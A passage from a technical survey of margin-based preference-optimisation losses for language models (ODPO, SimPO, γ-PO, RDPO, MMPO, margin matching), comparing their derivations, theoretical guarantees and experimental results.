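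The loss is a reasonable training signal, but $\sigma(a - m)$ is not the probability of the label, so it no longer estimates how often labellers would agree. It is the probability that the chosen response wins by more than $m$. Adding the probability that the rejected response wins by more than $m$ does not give 1, because that total leaves out the cases where neither response wins by more than $m$. With $a = 0$ and $m = 3$, the total is less than 0.1.

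In their experiments the offset is the logarithm of the score difference $d$, which turns the loss into

$$-\log\sigma(a - \log d) = \log\big(1 + d\,e^{-a}\big).$$

The slope is $-d/(d + e^a)$. At $a = 0$ it is −0.17 for the close pair and −0.75 for the lopsided one, compared with −0.50 for both under DPO. When $a$ is large, the slope is close to $-d\,e^{-a}$, so the method approximates DPO with each pair weighted by its score difference. The offset is negative when $d$ is below 1, so reaching a given loss takes a smaller $a$ than under DPO for near ties and a larger $a$ for clear wins.

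Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. They ran both DPO and ODPO at 14 values of $\beta$ and identified the runs with the best trade-off between positive sentiment and KL divergence from the starting model. With 5,000 and 10,000 preference pairs, all of the best runs used ODPO, and with 7,500 pairs, 66% did. In a second task, they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to avoid toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ODPO cut toxicity almost in half while DPO barely reduced it, but with 10,000 pairs DPO nearly matched ODPO.

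The evidence on summarisation is weaker. The offsets came from human quality ratings on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 compared the two methods' summaries of 100 test posts at five sampling temperatures, and ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% result is clearly above 50%.

The form of the offset also mattered. In the sentiment task, the logarithmic offset reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while the unscaled difference needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward. This is consistent with the slopes above, because the unscaled difference never relaxes the requirement on a pair.

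### SimPO's constant margin

The best-known offset uses no scores at all. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, subtract a constant $\gamma$ from the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. They recommend $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the floor is an average log-probability 0.5 higher per token for the chosen response. Quality first improved as they raised $\gamma$ and then declined.

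The average log-probability is close to what a model maximises when it generates text, whereas DPO's implicit reward is relative to the reference policy. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval (21.5% against 15.1% with a Mistral base model). Unlike DPO, SimPO also normalises for length and uses no reference policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the margin $\gamma$.

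### Margins that adapt to the data

A constant margin sets the same floor for a near tie and a clear win. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, give each pair its own margin $\gamma_i$, based on the policy's current implicit margin. During training, their method, γ-PO, chooses the margins in each batch to minimise

$$-\log\sigma(a_i - \gamma_i)$$

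averaged over the pairs, plus $\tau$ times a KL penalty that keeps the margins' shares of their total close to equal. The first term favours small margins, most strongly for pairs with a small $a_i$. The result is a higher floor for pairs that the policy already separates well and a lower one for pairs it finds ambiguous.

The γ-PO paper interprets its adjusted margins as label smoothing, the technique behind conservative DPO, with more smoothing for ambiguous pairs. Its theorem supports this only loosely. The theorem assumes that the change in the margin is small compared with $a_i$, which fails for the most ambiguous pairs. It also equates the values of the two losses, which implies a negative error rate when the margin is lowered on a correctly ordered pair. Comparing the slopes of the losses gives better support, because lowering the margin reduces the gradient on a pair, as smoothing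 does. But smoothing also makes the optimum finite, and γ-PO does not.

The policy's own confidence is also an odd measure of a label's reliability, because it can't distinguish a mislabelled pair from a correctly labelled pair that the policy gets wrong. γ-PO trains less strongly on both. In the experiments, a reward model picked the best and worst of five responses to form each pair, so the developers had external scores, which they then discarded.

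γ-PO improved SimPO's average score on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard for all four models tested, by 2.1 to 5.8 points. It also improved DPO's, by 1.1 to 6.2 points. When Sun, Wu and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, Mistral's average fell from 26.9 to 23.1 with SimPO and from 29.0 to 24.7 with γ-PO. The dynamic margins thus kept most of their lead, but the noise did them slightly more damage.

In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) address a different problem, which is that SimPO's best $\gamma$ depends on the dataset. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on pairs with small and large reward gaps. On the small-gap pairs, the win rate rose from 3% to 49% as they lowered $\gamma$ from 6 to 1, while on the large-gap pairs it stayed between 30% and 31%. Part of this contrast arises because they used $\beta = 2$ for the small gaps and $\beta = 10$ for the large ones, so a $\gamma$ of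 6 required a gap of 3 per token in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

Their remedy divides the gap by the size of the two average log-probabilities together, which cancels $\beta$:

$$g = \frac{\ell_w - \ell_l}{|\ell_w + \ell_l|}, \qquad \ell = \frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi(y \mid x).$$

Averages of −0.8 and −1.2 give $g = 0.2$, and $g$ always lies between −1 and 1. The loss is the squared shortfall of $g$ from a target $\xi$, and once $g$ exceeds the target, the gradient nearly vanishes. The developer sets $\xi$ from the gaps that the untrained model assigns to the dataset. Fan and colleagues use the 95th percentile for pairs chosen by a strong reward model, which tend to have small gaps, and the 99.9th for pairs chosen by a weak one. The loss with these targets beat SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points in length-controlled win rate in four settings. The target depends on the dataset but is the same for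 every pair in it.

In one of their ablations, they replaced the floor with a two-sided target by letting the squared loss also pull $g$ back towards $\xi$ from above. A Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate dropped from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the 24.0% it had before training. This is strong evidence against a constant two-sided target in a loss without a reference policy. It is weaker evidence against margin matching, where a clear win has a high target, so $g$ can rise much further before the loss pulls it back.

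### A comparison on human-graded preferences

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, compared several of these losses on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people also recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen response. They trained Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. A reward model then judged the responses against those of a DPO-trained model of the same size, on one set of 400 prompts and another of 800. The win rates in per cent were:

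| Method | 1B, 400 | 1B, 800 | 8B, 400 | 8B, 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset proportional to preference strength | 50.5 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 54.8 |
| ODPO | 53.9 | 51.4 | 55.5 | 52.8 |
| γ-PO applied to DPO | 47.3 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 49.8 |
| SimPO | 54.1 | 51.2 | 61.0 | 58.9 |
| Their method | 62.6 | 61.5 | 68.0 | 65.3 |

The 95% intervals are about ±5 points for 400 prompts and ±3.4 for 800, so most of the gains for ODPO and γ-PO could be due to chance. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Khorasani and colleagues did not fully retune the older methods. Even so, the offset by itself seems to add little in these results.

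Their own method divides $a - m$ by a scale $q(x)$ for each prompt, giving the loss $-\log\sigma\big((a - m)/q(x)\big)$, and normalises the log-ratios by length. A larger $q$ leaves the floor unchanged but makes the loss less sensitive around it, which suits prompts where people's judgments are noisy. A small network predicts $q$ after training on the errors of five auxiliary policies, which adds substantial computation. With $q$ fixed at 1, the 8B model's win rates were 62.0% and 56.6%, so the learned scale accounts for a good part of the improvement.

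### RDPO, RIPO and ML-RDPO

In the offset losses described so far, the margin is a requirement added to the label. Viano and colleagues instead derive their loss by treating labels and ratings as two sources of information about the labellers' hidden reward. A rating $\hat r(x,y)$ can come from a reward model, a person or another language model.

Their first method, Ratings DPO (RDPO), adds the rating to the reward in the standard objective:

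$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,\hat r(x,y)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $r$ is the unknown reward to be learned from the labels, and a smaller $\beta_1$ expresses more trust in the ratings. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta + \hat r/\beta_1)$. Solving for $r$, as in DPO's derivation, and again writing $u$ for the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, gives

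$$r(x,y) = \beta\log u - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\hat r(x,y) + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula yields

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = -\log\sigma(a - b), \qquad b = \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\big[\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big].$$

This is ODPO with an unscaled offset, and $\beta/\beta_1$ corresponds to $\eta$. The derivation shows that the loss pushes past $b$ because the labels add their own reward to the one from the ratings, so the same preference is counted twice. With 100 labels on the lopsided pair, 95 of them for the chosen response, the optimum is finite, at $3 + 2.9 = 5.9$.

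Dividing RDPO's objective by $1 + \eta$ gives a weighted average of the two rewards with a penalty of $\beta/(1+\eta)$, so at $\eta = 1$ the penalty is half of DPO's at the same $\beta$.

Ratings IPO (RIPO) is the squared form, $(a - b - \tfrac12)^2$. It adds IPO's constant of one half to the reward margin, which is the target in the squared matching loss, and it corrects overshoot.

ML-RDPO, where ML stands for maximum likelihood, treats the label and the rating gap as independent measurements of one reward difference. The label follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the rating gap follows a normal distribution centred on the true difference with variance $V$. Multiplying the two likelihoods, taking the negative logarithm and substituting $a$ for the reward difference gives

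$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML-RDPO}} = -\log\sigma(a) + \frac{(a - b)^2}{2V},$$

with $\eta = 1$ in $b$. This is DPO's loss plus squared margin matching, and noisier ratings get less weight. Setting the slope to zero gives $a = b + V\sigma(-a)$, so the label raises the target by less than $V$. The optimal implicit margins for the running example, with $\eta = 1$ throughout, are:

| Loss | Close pair ($b = 0.2$) | Lopsided pair ($b = 3$) |
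|---|---|---|
| RDPO, one label | infinite | infinite |
| RDPO, 100 labels | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| RIPO | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| ML-RDPO, $V = 1$ | 0.56 | 3.05 |
| ML-RDPO, $V = 0.01$ | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| Margin matching | 0.2 | 3 |

### What the theorems guarantee

Viano and colleagues bound how far each trained policy falls short of the best one on the KL-penalised objective. Let $E_{\text{rat}}$ be the mean squared error between the rating gaps and the true reward differences, and let $E_{\text{lab}}$ be the corresponding error bound for rewards learned from $N$ labels. For true rewards between 0 and $R$, $E_{\text{lab}}$ is proportional to $R^2e^{4R}/N$.

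RDPO's policy rests on a weighted average of the two estimates. With weight $\alpha$ on the ratings, the squared error of this average is at most

$$2(1-\alpha)^2E_{\text{lab}} + 2\alpha^2E_{\text{rat}}.$$

The best weight is $\alpha = E_{\text{lab}}/(E_{\text{lab}} + E_{\text{rat}})$, which corresponds to $\beta/\beta_1 = E_{\text{lab}}/E_{\text{rat}}$. The bound is then less than twice the smaller of the two errors, and the policy's shortfall is at most proportional to

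$$\sqrt{C\,\min\{E_{\text{lab}},\, E_{\text{rat}}\}},$$

where $C$ is the largest coverage coefficient of any policy that training could produce. The better source therefore governs the guarantee. Because of the factor of two, the theorem doesn't establish that combining the sources beats using the better one alone. The developer also needs to know both errors to set $\beta_1$, so the protection against bad ratings is not automatic.

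For ML-RDPO the shortfall is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,\min\{R^2e^{R},\; R^2 + V\}}{N}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The exponential term applies to learning from labels alone, and it arises because win probabilities level off. With a reward difference of 9, a labeller picks the worse response about once in 8,000 comparisons, and with a difference of 10, about once in 22,000. Telling the two apart from labels takes tens of thousands of comparisons, while a rating gap measures the difference directly.

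This improvement comes from the ratings, not from combining them with labels. The authors state that the same proof gives a bound with $R^2 + V$ for pure squared matching. Adding the DPO term protects against very noisy ratings.

The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- Both responses in a pair are independent draws from the same policy, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The network can represent the optimal policy for every reward function within the range (realisability).
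- The data cover the responses of every policy that training could produce, so that $C$ is not huge.
- For RDPO, $a - b$ stays between $-R$ and $R$; for ML-RDPO, $a$ does.
- For ML-RDPO, the rating errors are normal, average zero and are independent of the labels.

The limit on $a - b$ rules out the unlimited growth that the RDPO loss encourages. Adding a penalty to enforce the limit slightly improved two of the three larger models and slightly worsened the third. ML-RDPO assumes that the noise contains no systematic errors, such as a rater's preference for long answers. The independence assumption fails in the main dataset, UltraFeedback, because the labels and ratings come from the same GPT-4 scores.

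### Experiments and the choice of trust

Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Zephyr) and measured their win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and came second or third in the others. ML-RDPO was best for Mistral and Zephyr on AlpacaEval. NVIDIA's RPO, which uses a KL matching loss, was best for Llama on AlpacaEval and weaker elsewhere.

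All three of RDPO's wins were on Arena-Hard, while a loss with a finite target won every time on AlpacaEval. On this evidence, neither a floor nor a two-sided target is better in general.

ML-RDPO's results also complicate the case for combining the label with the margin. At the setting used, $V = 0.01$, its optimum is within 0.01 of the reward margin, so it is almost a pure matching loss. Yet it did better than the squared matching loss of Fisch and colleagues, which has practically the same optimum. That squared loss was trained at a tenth of the learning rate, so the difference in performance is probably due more to the training settings than to the label.

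The trust parameter had a large effect. For Zephyr, which scored 15.1% on AlpacaEval before training, the win rates were:

| RDPO: $\beta_1$ | Win rate (%) | ML-RDPO: $V$ | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 1/10 | 23.4 | 1/10 | 17.7 |
| 1/40 | 17.8 | 1/50 | 19.1 |
| 1/100 | 16.0 | 1/100 | 23.5 |
| 1/125 | 15.2 | 1/200 | 19.6 |

The standard errors are at most 1.5 points. RDPO's gain disappears with too much trust, and too little brings it close to DPO, where it did worse here than no training. If plain DPO also harmed this model at that learning rate, it was an easy baseline to beat. The new methods were each tried at five settings on Zephyr, while most of the others ran at a default $\beta$ of 0.1. RDPO's best setting has $\eta = 1$, which also gave it half of DPO's effective penalty.

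The best setting did not carry over to small models. For SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters it was $\beta_1 = 0.005$, which means trusting the same kind of ratings far more. Nothing in the theory explains why the best setting should depend on model size. RDPO was clearly the best method at 1.7 billion parameters, but RPO and RIPO beat it at 135 million.

To test robustness, they swapped the two responses' ratings in 10% and then 30% of the pairs while leaving the labels alone. Llama's win rate hardly changed with $\beta_1 = 1/10$ but fell quickly with $\beta_1 = 1/40$. A swapped rating turns the offset from $b$ into $-b$. On the lopsided pair with $\eta = 1$, this changes the initial slope from −0.95 to −0.047, so the pair has almost no effect on RDPO's initial update. Margin matching would train the policy towards a margin of −3, which favours the rejected response. When random noise was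 added to the ratings instead, the two RDPO settings performed about equally at low noise, and the more cautious one, $\beta_1 = 1/10$, did better at high noise.

Some pairs may also lack ratings. ML-RDPO can drop the rating term for those pairs, whereas RDPO first needs a model to estimate their ratings. With half of the ratings removed, ML-RDPO still outperformed DPO on Mistral.

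## Tests of margins against labels, and the effect of a weak reward model

Most comparisons of preference losses use one source to label the pairs and another to judge the trained model, so a loss can fit its data well and still score badly. To avoid this, Sun and colleagues used a single reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, to decide which response in each pair is better and by how much, and to evaluate the trained model. The win rates therefore measure how well each method optimises the preferences behind its data, but not whether people would like the results. The margins are exactly right by definition, which is the most favourable condition for margin matching.

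### One judge for labels, margins and evaluation

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B and 70B base versions of Llama 3 on 100,000 responses from Nemotron-4 340B Instruct. The fine-tuned models then generated several responses to each of 120,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each prompt, Sun and colleagues used the judge's scores to pick the best response and paired it with a random one.

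Sun and colleagues trained with each offline method for one pass over the pairs, about 470 steps. They picked settings and checkpoints by the judge's average score on 1,024 validation prompts. They measured win rates against the fine-tuned model on 1,024 test prompts from the same collection and on the AlpacaEval prompts, with the same reward model, rather than GPT-4, as the judge. In a preliminary run, the judge's scores rose clearly during training, while MT-bench scores fluctuated too much to show a trend.

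The offline win rates in per cent were:

| Method | 8B, test | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, test | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 71.6 ± 2.0 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| SimPO | 71.6 ± 1.1 | 72.0 ± 1.6 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| KL matching, 2 responses | 69.1 ± 1.5 | 72.8 ± 0.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| KL matching, 4 responses | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 72.3 ± 0.3 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Squared matching, 2 responses | 63.3 ± 1.3 | 62.8 ± 0.2 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
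| Squared matching, 4 responses | 60.1 ± 0.3 | 63.8 ± 1.1 | 76.1 | 73.4 |

The 8B figures are averages of three runs with 95% intervals, and each 70B figure comes from one run. At 8B, KL matching on pairs scores 1.4 points below DPO on the test prompts and 1.2 points above it on AlpacaEval. At 70B, it scores 3.0 points below DPO on the test prompts and 1.3 points below on AlpacaEval, but the choice of 1,024 test prompts alone adds an uncertainty of about 2.5 points to each test figure. Squared matching on pairs scores 7 to 10 points below DPO in every comparison. Using four responses per prompt instead of two has no consistent effect.

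Online training produced larger differences. Sun and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt from the current policy, scored them with the true judge and trained for at most 250 steps, which used 13% of the prompts. Online KL matching reached 78.6% on the test prompts at 8B and 85.7% at 70B. The online squared loss, which is equivalent to RLOO, reached 77.9% and 78.5%. Several of the 70B RLOO runs crashed, and in the learning curves RLOO moved away from the reference policy faster and gained reward more slowly.

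At 70B, RLOO did worse than offline DPO, so online training alone was not enough to beat a label-only method. Both online methods use the scores, and Sun and colleagues did not run DPO online. Their results therefore favour KL over squared error for online training but can't show how much the margins contributed.

### Why accurate margins did not beat labels

One possible explanation is that the tuned version of KL matching hardly used the margins. Sun and colleagues do not report which $\eta$ they selected from their offline range of 1 to 100, and the typical score gap has to be inferred. At 8B, DPO raised the average score by 0.22 and won 70.5% of comparisons. If score differences are roughly normal, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.4. For a gap of 0.4, the target probability $\sigma(b)$ is 0.60 at $\eta = 1$, 0.98 at $\eta = 10$, and practically 1, as in DPO, at $\eta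 = 100$.

The poor result for squared error is indirect evidence that the $\eta$ selected for KL matching was large. Squared matching used $\eta = 1$, where a typical margin of 0.4 is small enough that the squared and KL distances have nearly proportional slopes. If KL matching had also used $\eta = 1$, the two methods should have performed about equally at the same $\beta$. KL matching did 6 points better on the 8B test prompts, so its best $\eta$ was probably well above 1. The advantage could also have come from a smaller $\beta$, since the KL search covered lower values than the squared search.

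The test bed also lacks two of the problems that margins are meant to solve. Its labels contain no noise, so there is less reason to treat close pairs cautiously. A response that scores 0.05 higher always wins, whereas human labellers would often disagree about such a pair. Short training and selecting the checkpoint with the true judge also protect DPO from the overfitting that an infinite target causes over many passes.

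### Graded targets from ratings and votes

In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested the same KL loss on noisier data and found gains. Their method, MMPO, replaces DPO's implied target probability of 1 with $\sigma(\gamma m)$, where $m$ is the quality gap between the two responses and $\gamma$ corresponds to $\eta$. They took the gaps from sources other than the preference labels, using GPT-4's ratings on a ten-point scale for UltraFeedback and net votes for SHP, a dataset of answers to Reddit posts.

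The MT-bench scores, which GPT-4 assigns on a ten-point scale, were:

| Model and data | Before | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains on SHP, the Reddit data, are much larger. A quarter of its pairs differ by at most two votes, and half by at most seven. With $\gamma = 0.3$, the setting for the 7B model, a gap of two votes gives a target of 0.65, a gap of seven gives 0.89, and a gap of 27 gives more than 0.999. About half the pairs therefore have a target clearly below 1, while the quarter with the largest gaps is trained almost as in DPO.

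In one pair, two answers about why the machines in the *Terminator* films are so bad at exterminating people have 142 and 140 votes. The DPO-trained model gave the first answer an implicit win probability of 0.96, while the MMPO-trained model gave it 0.69. A two-vote difference is weak evidence of quality, so 0.69 is more sensible.

The 0.13-point lead at 7B on UltraFeedback is not convincing. When Kim and colleagues removed the 6% of pairs with tied ratings, whose labels should hold little information, DPO's score fell from 7.40 to 6.93. Either these ties matter for some unknown reason, or MT-bench scores vary between runs by more than the gap between the methods. Kim and colleagues also used MT-bench to choose the checkpoints they reported. GPT-4 supplied both the ratings and the MT-bench grades, so the margins could have taught the policy more about what GPT-4 prefers. The Reddit result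 does not have this last problem, because the votes came from people.

Other ways of softening DPO did worse on UltraFeedback. Conservative DPO scored 7.12 with an error rate of either 0.1 or 0.2, and IPO scored 6.50. In the third pass over the data, DPO's implicit margins on validation pairs rose sharply and its MT-bench score fell, whereas MMPO's margins stayed moderate and its score improved. Sun and colleagues stopped after one pass, before such an effect would have appeared.

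MMPO also raised the 7B model's accuracy from 73.0% to 75.6% on RewardBench, which tests whether a model ranks the better of two responses higher. The model's implicit win probabilities were closer to the actual win frequencies too. But a model that ranks responses more accurately does not necessarily write better responses.

### Better ranking, worse writing

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) found exactly this split. PaLM 2-L, a Google model, compared two responses and gave each a probability of being better. The researchers trained a smaller model, PaLM 2-XS, on either these probabilities or the binary labels derived from them. The soft version has the same gradient as KL matching. PaLM 2-L also judged the results, against its own responses and GPT-4's. The win rates in per cent were:

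| Data | Opponent | DPO | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | PaLM 2-L | 16.9 | 17.2 |
| Helpful dialogue | PaLM 2-L | 86.2 | 83.3 |
| Everyday plans | PaLM 2-L | 83.2 | 76.0 |
| Everyday plans | GPT-4 | 66.2 | 35.7 |

The soft labels did worst on the everyday plans, such as the steps for seeing a film, where many of the probabilities were moderate. Yet the model trained on soft labels was the best on average at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer. DPO's accuracy fell from 94% on pairs like its training data to 62–66% on pairs that included plans from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

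The paper attributes this to a mismatch between fitting preferences and generating text. Suppose the reference policy is six times as likely to write a mediocre response as a good one, and the good one wins 75% of comparisons. With $\beta = 1$, matching the margin triples the good response's relative probability, so the mediocre one is still twice as likely. A system that always outputs its most probable response will still output the mediocre one. DPO keeps raising the margin, which eventually makes the good response more likely.

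This is an argument against a target that is too low relative to $\beta$. Raising $\eta/\beta$ would also make the good response the most likely one. But when a labeller's probabilities are used unchanged, $\eta$ is fixed at 1, so only a smaller $\beta$ can do this. That fits the suggestion that KL matching worked best in Sun and colleagues' tests with a large $\eta$.

The paper's own method uses the probability $p$ as a weight on the implicit margin instead of as a target:

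$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,a\big).$$

At $a = 0$ the weighted loss has the same slope as KL matching, $-(2p-1)/2$, which is −0.05 for the close pair and −0.45 for the lopsided one. The two losses differ only as $a$ grows, because the weighted loss has no finite target and never pulls the margin back. On everyday plans the weighted loss won 85.5% against PaLM 2-L and 72.4% against GPT-4, better than both DPO and soft labels. In this test, the graded signal helped as a weight, and the finite target hurt. But the weighted loss used a larger $\beta$ than DPO, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

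### Deliberately biased preference data

Fisch and colleagues took the margins from a reward model trained only on the policy's own training labels. To produce those labels, they trained an "oracle" reward model on human judgments of Reddit summaries and relabelled every pair with it. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs where the lengths differed by at least 10%. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary was preferred between 20% and 80% of the time. Every label agreed with the oracle, but the selection made length a misleading sign of quality.

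For each training set, they trained a new reward model on the biased pairs, then trained a policy to match its margins using the squared loss. All policies and reward models started from PaLM 2-XS. The oracle scored the policies' summaries, so a policy that had only learnt the selected length preference would do badly.

Margin matching beat both DPO and IPO at every bias level where the longer summary won half the time or less ($p < 0.01$), and also where the longer summary won more than 60% of the time. Fisch and colleagues do not claim a significant advantage at 60%, which is close to the natural rate. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs, more than five passes over the data, so label-only methods had much more opportunity to overfit than in Sun and colleagues' test.

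A Gemini model judged the results on Anthropic's helpfulness data without added bias. Margin matching won 65.6% of comparisons with the fine-tuned starting model, and DPO won 64.2%. When the two methods were compared directly, each won 48.2% of comparisons, and the rest were ties.

These results also make the case against squared error less clear. The squared loss performed as well as DPO here but far worse than it in Sun and colleagues' tests. Fisch and colleagues searched values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100, so Sun and colleagues' result may have depended partly on the tuning range or the scale of the scores.

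### Pessimistic training over several reward models

If the only reward model is wrong, matching its margins reproduces its mistakes. Fisch and colleagues therefore also consider a family $\mathcal{S}$ of plausible reward models and look for the policy with the best worst-case result:

$$\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{S}}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

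Subtracting the reference policy's average reward cancels constant differences between the reward models. For a single reward model $r$ with optimal policy $\pi_r$, the maximum has a simple form. Substituting $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant turns the reward difference into

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

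The penalty cancels the first term, which leaves $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r)$. According to their Theorem 2, which swaps the maximum and minimum, the solution is the candidate policy $\pi_r$ with the smallest such divergence, meaning the one closest to the reference policy among those given by the reward models.

The swap requires a family that contains the averages of its members, and a list of five reward models does not contain them. Suppose one reward model scores response A above response B by some amount, another scores B above A by the same amount, and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability. Keeping the reference policy gives the best worst-case result, and optimising the average of the two rewards would lead to that choice, but optimising either reward alone would not.

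In practice the training loss is

$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{S}} (a - b_r)^2 + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

where $b_r$ is the margin under reward model $r$, and $\gamma$ is now the weight of the extra penalty. Each batch uses whichever reward model the policy already matches best, while the penalty pulls the policy towards the reference.

Fisch and colleagues built five reward models from subsets of the biased data in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. This ensemble generally gave the best results when the training data favoured short summaries. Tracking which reward model the policy matched showed that this was because it mostly followed those trained on subsets with the opposite bias. On the helpfulness data the gain was small, with 49.7% wins and 46.9% losses against DPO.

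The ensemble's success depended on knowing that length was the misleading feature, so a developer who doesn't know which feature is misleading can't build a useful ensemble in the same way. Pessimism alone explains little of the improvement. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training gave no gain, and adding the KL penalty to DPO without any reward model gave no benefit over margin matching.

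### Optimising a learnt reward model online

Sun and colleagues' last experiment was much less favourable to learnt reward models. They assumed that the developer has the preference data but can't consult the true judge. They trained new reward models on that data for one pass, starting from the fine-tuned Llama models, and repeated the online runs with these in place of the judge. The test win rates in per cent, still according to the true judge, were:

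| Training | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO on the labels | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| Online KL matching, true judge | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Online KL matching, learnt reward model | 57.3 | 52.9 |
| RLOO, learnt reward model | 57.3 | 52.6 |

During training, the learnt reward model's score kept rising while the true judge's score fell, which is reward over-optimisation. The table probably understates the damage, because Sun and colleagues chose checkpoints by the true judge's score on validation prompts. A developer without access to the judge might have stopped training later and ended up with a worse policy.

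The choice of loss made almost no difference to this failure, because a more stable optimiser doesn't help when the scores stop tracking quality. KL matching and RLOO ended within about half a point of each other on the test prompts, although KL matching had been 7 points better at 70B with the true judge.

The 8B reward model used the Bradley–Terry loss, while the 70B one used a regression loss, so we can't conclude from the table that larger models suffer more. Regression needs numerical targets, which makes the 8B run the cleaner test of learning from labels alone.

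These results are compatible with the success of Fisch and colleagues, who used a learnt reward model to score a fixed set of responses that resembled its training data. Online training instead favours new responses that score highly, including those whose reward scores are too high. Sun and colleagues did not test offline matching with their learnt reward models, so their experiment does not separate the effect of online sampling from that of weak margins.

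### What a margin adds to the same labels

A reward model trained only on the same preference labels as the policy adds no evidence about what people prefer. If it had the same form as the implicit reward and reached the same optimum, matching its margins would reproduce DPO's policy, because the reward model and DPO would minimise the same Bradley–Terry loss. Viano and colleagues proved a guarantee for combining ratings with labels, but it offers no improvement when the ratings are only as accurate as rewards learnt from those labels.

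The reward model can still generalise differently from DPO's policy. Suppose the close pair has one label, but the dataset contains many similar pairs with mixed labels. A well-regularised reward model may learn a gap near 0.2 from all of them, and the policy can train towards that gap instead of the single label. DPO's policy can also learn from the similar pairs, but it has no finite target for each pair. The developer can also stop training a separate reward model when its accuracy on held-out labels peaks, then train the policy for longer towards finite targets. Fisch and colleagues cite earlier findings that explicit reward models generalise better than DPO's implicit rewards. Better generalisation is the most likely source of their gains from a single reward model, since that model was trained on the same biased pairs as DPO.

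Ratings and votes contain information that binary labels lack, but annotators must agree on the scale. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) instead collects judgments about which of two preferences is stronger and infers margins from them. With randomly sampled comparisons, its method generated better responses than DPO with fixed or score-derived margins. Iterative sampling made the model better at ranking in-domain responses but worse at writing responses.

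A developer can also use such evidence to train the reward model. Kim and colleagues did this with GPT-4's ratings, then used the reward model to pick the best of up to 256 responses from the fine-tuned model. When the reward model was trained on binary labels, MT-bench scores peaked at 64 responses, and at the 2B model size they were slightly lower with 256. Scores kept rising when it was trained on graded targets instead.

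## What changes from one round to the next

One pass of margin matching produces a policy that no longer writes quite the responses it trained on, so the next round samples new ones. The standard loop starts from the fine-tuned model $\pi_0$ and repeats these steps for $t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$:

1. Sample two or more responses to each prompt from the current policy $\pi_t$.
2. Score them with the reward model and compute the reward margin $b$ of each pair.
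3. Train a copy of $\pi_t$ until its implicit margin, measured against $\pi_t$ as the reference policy, is close to $b$.
4. Call the result $\pi_{t+1}$ and use it as the new starting point, reference policy and source of responses.

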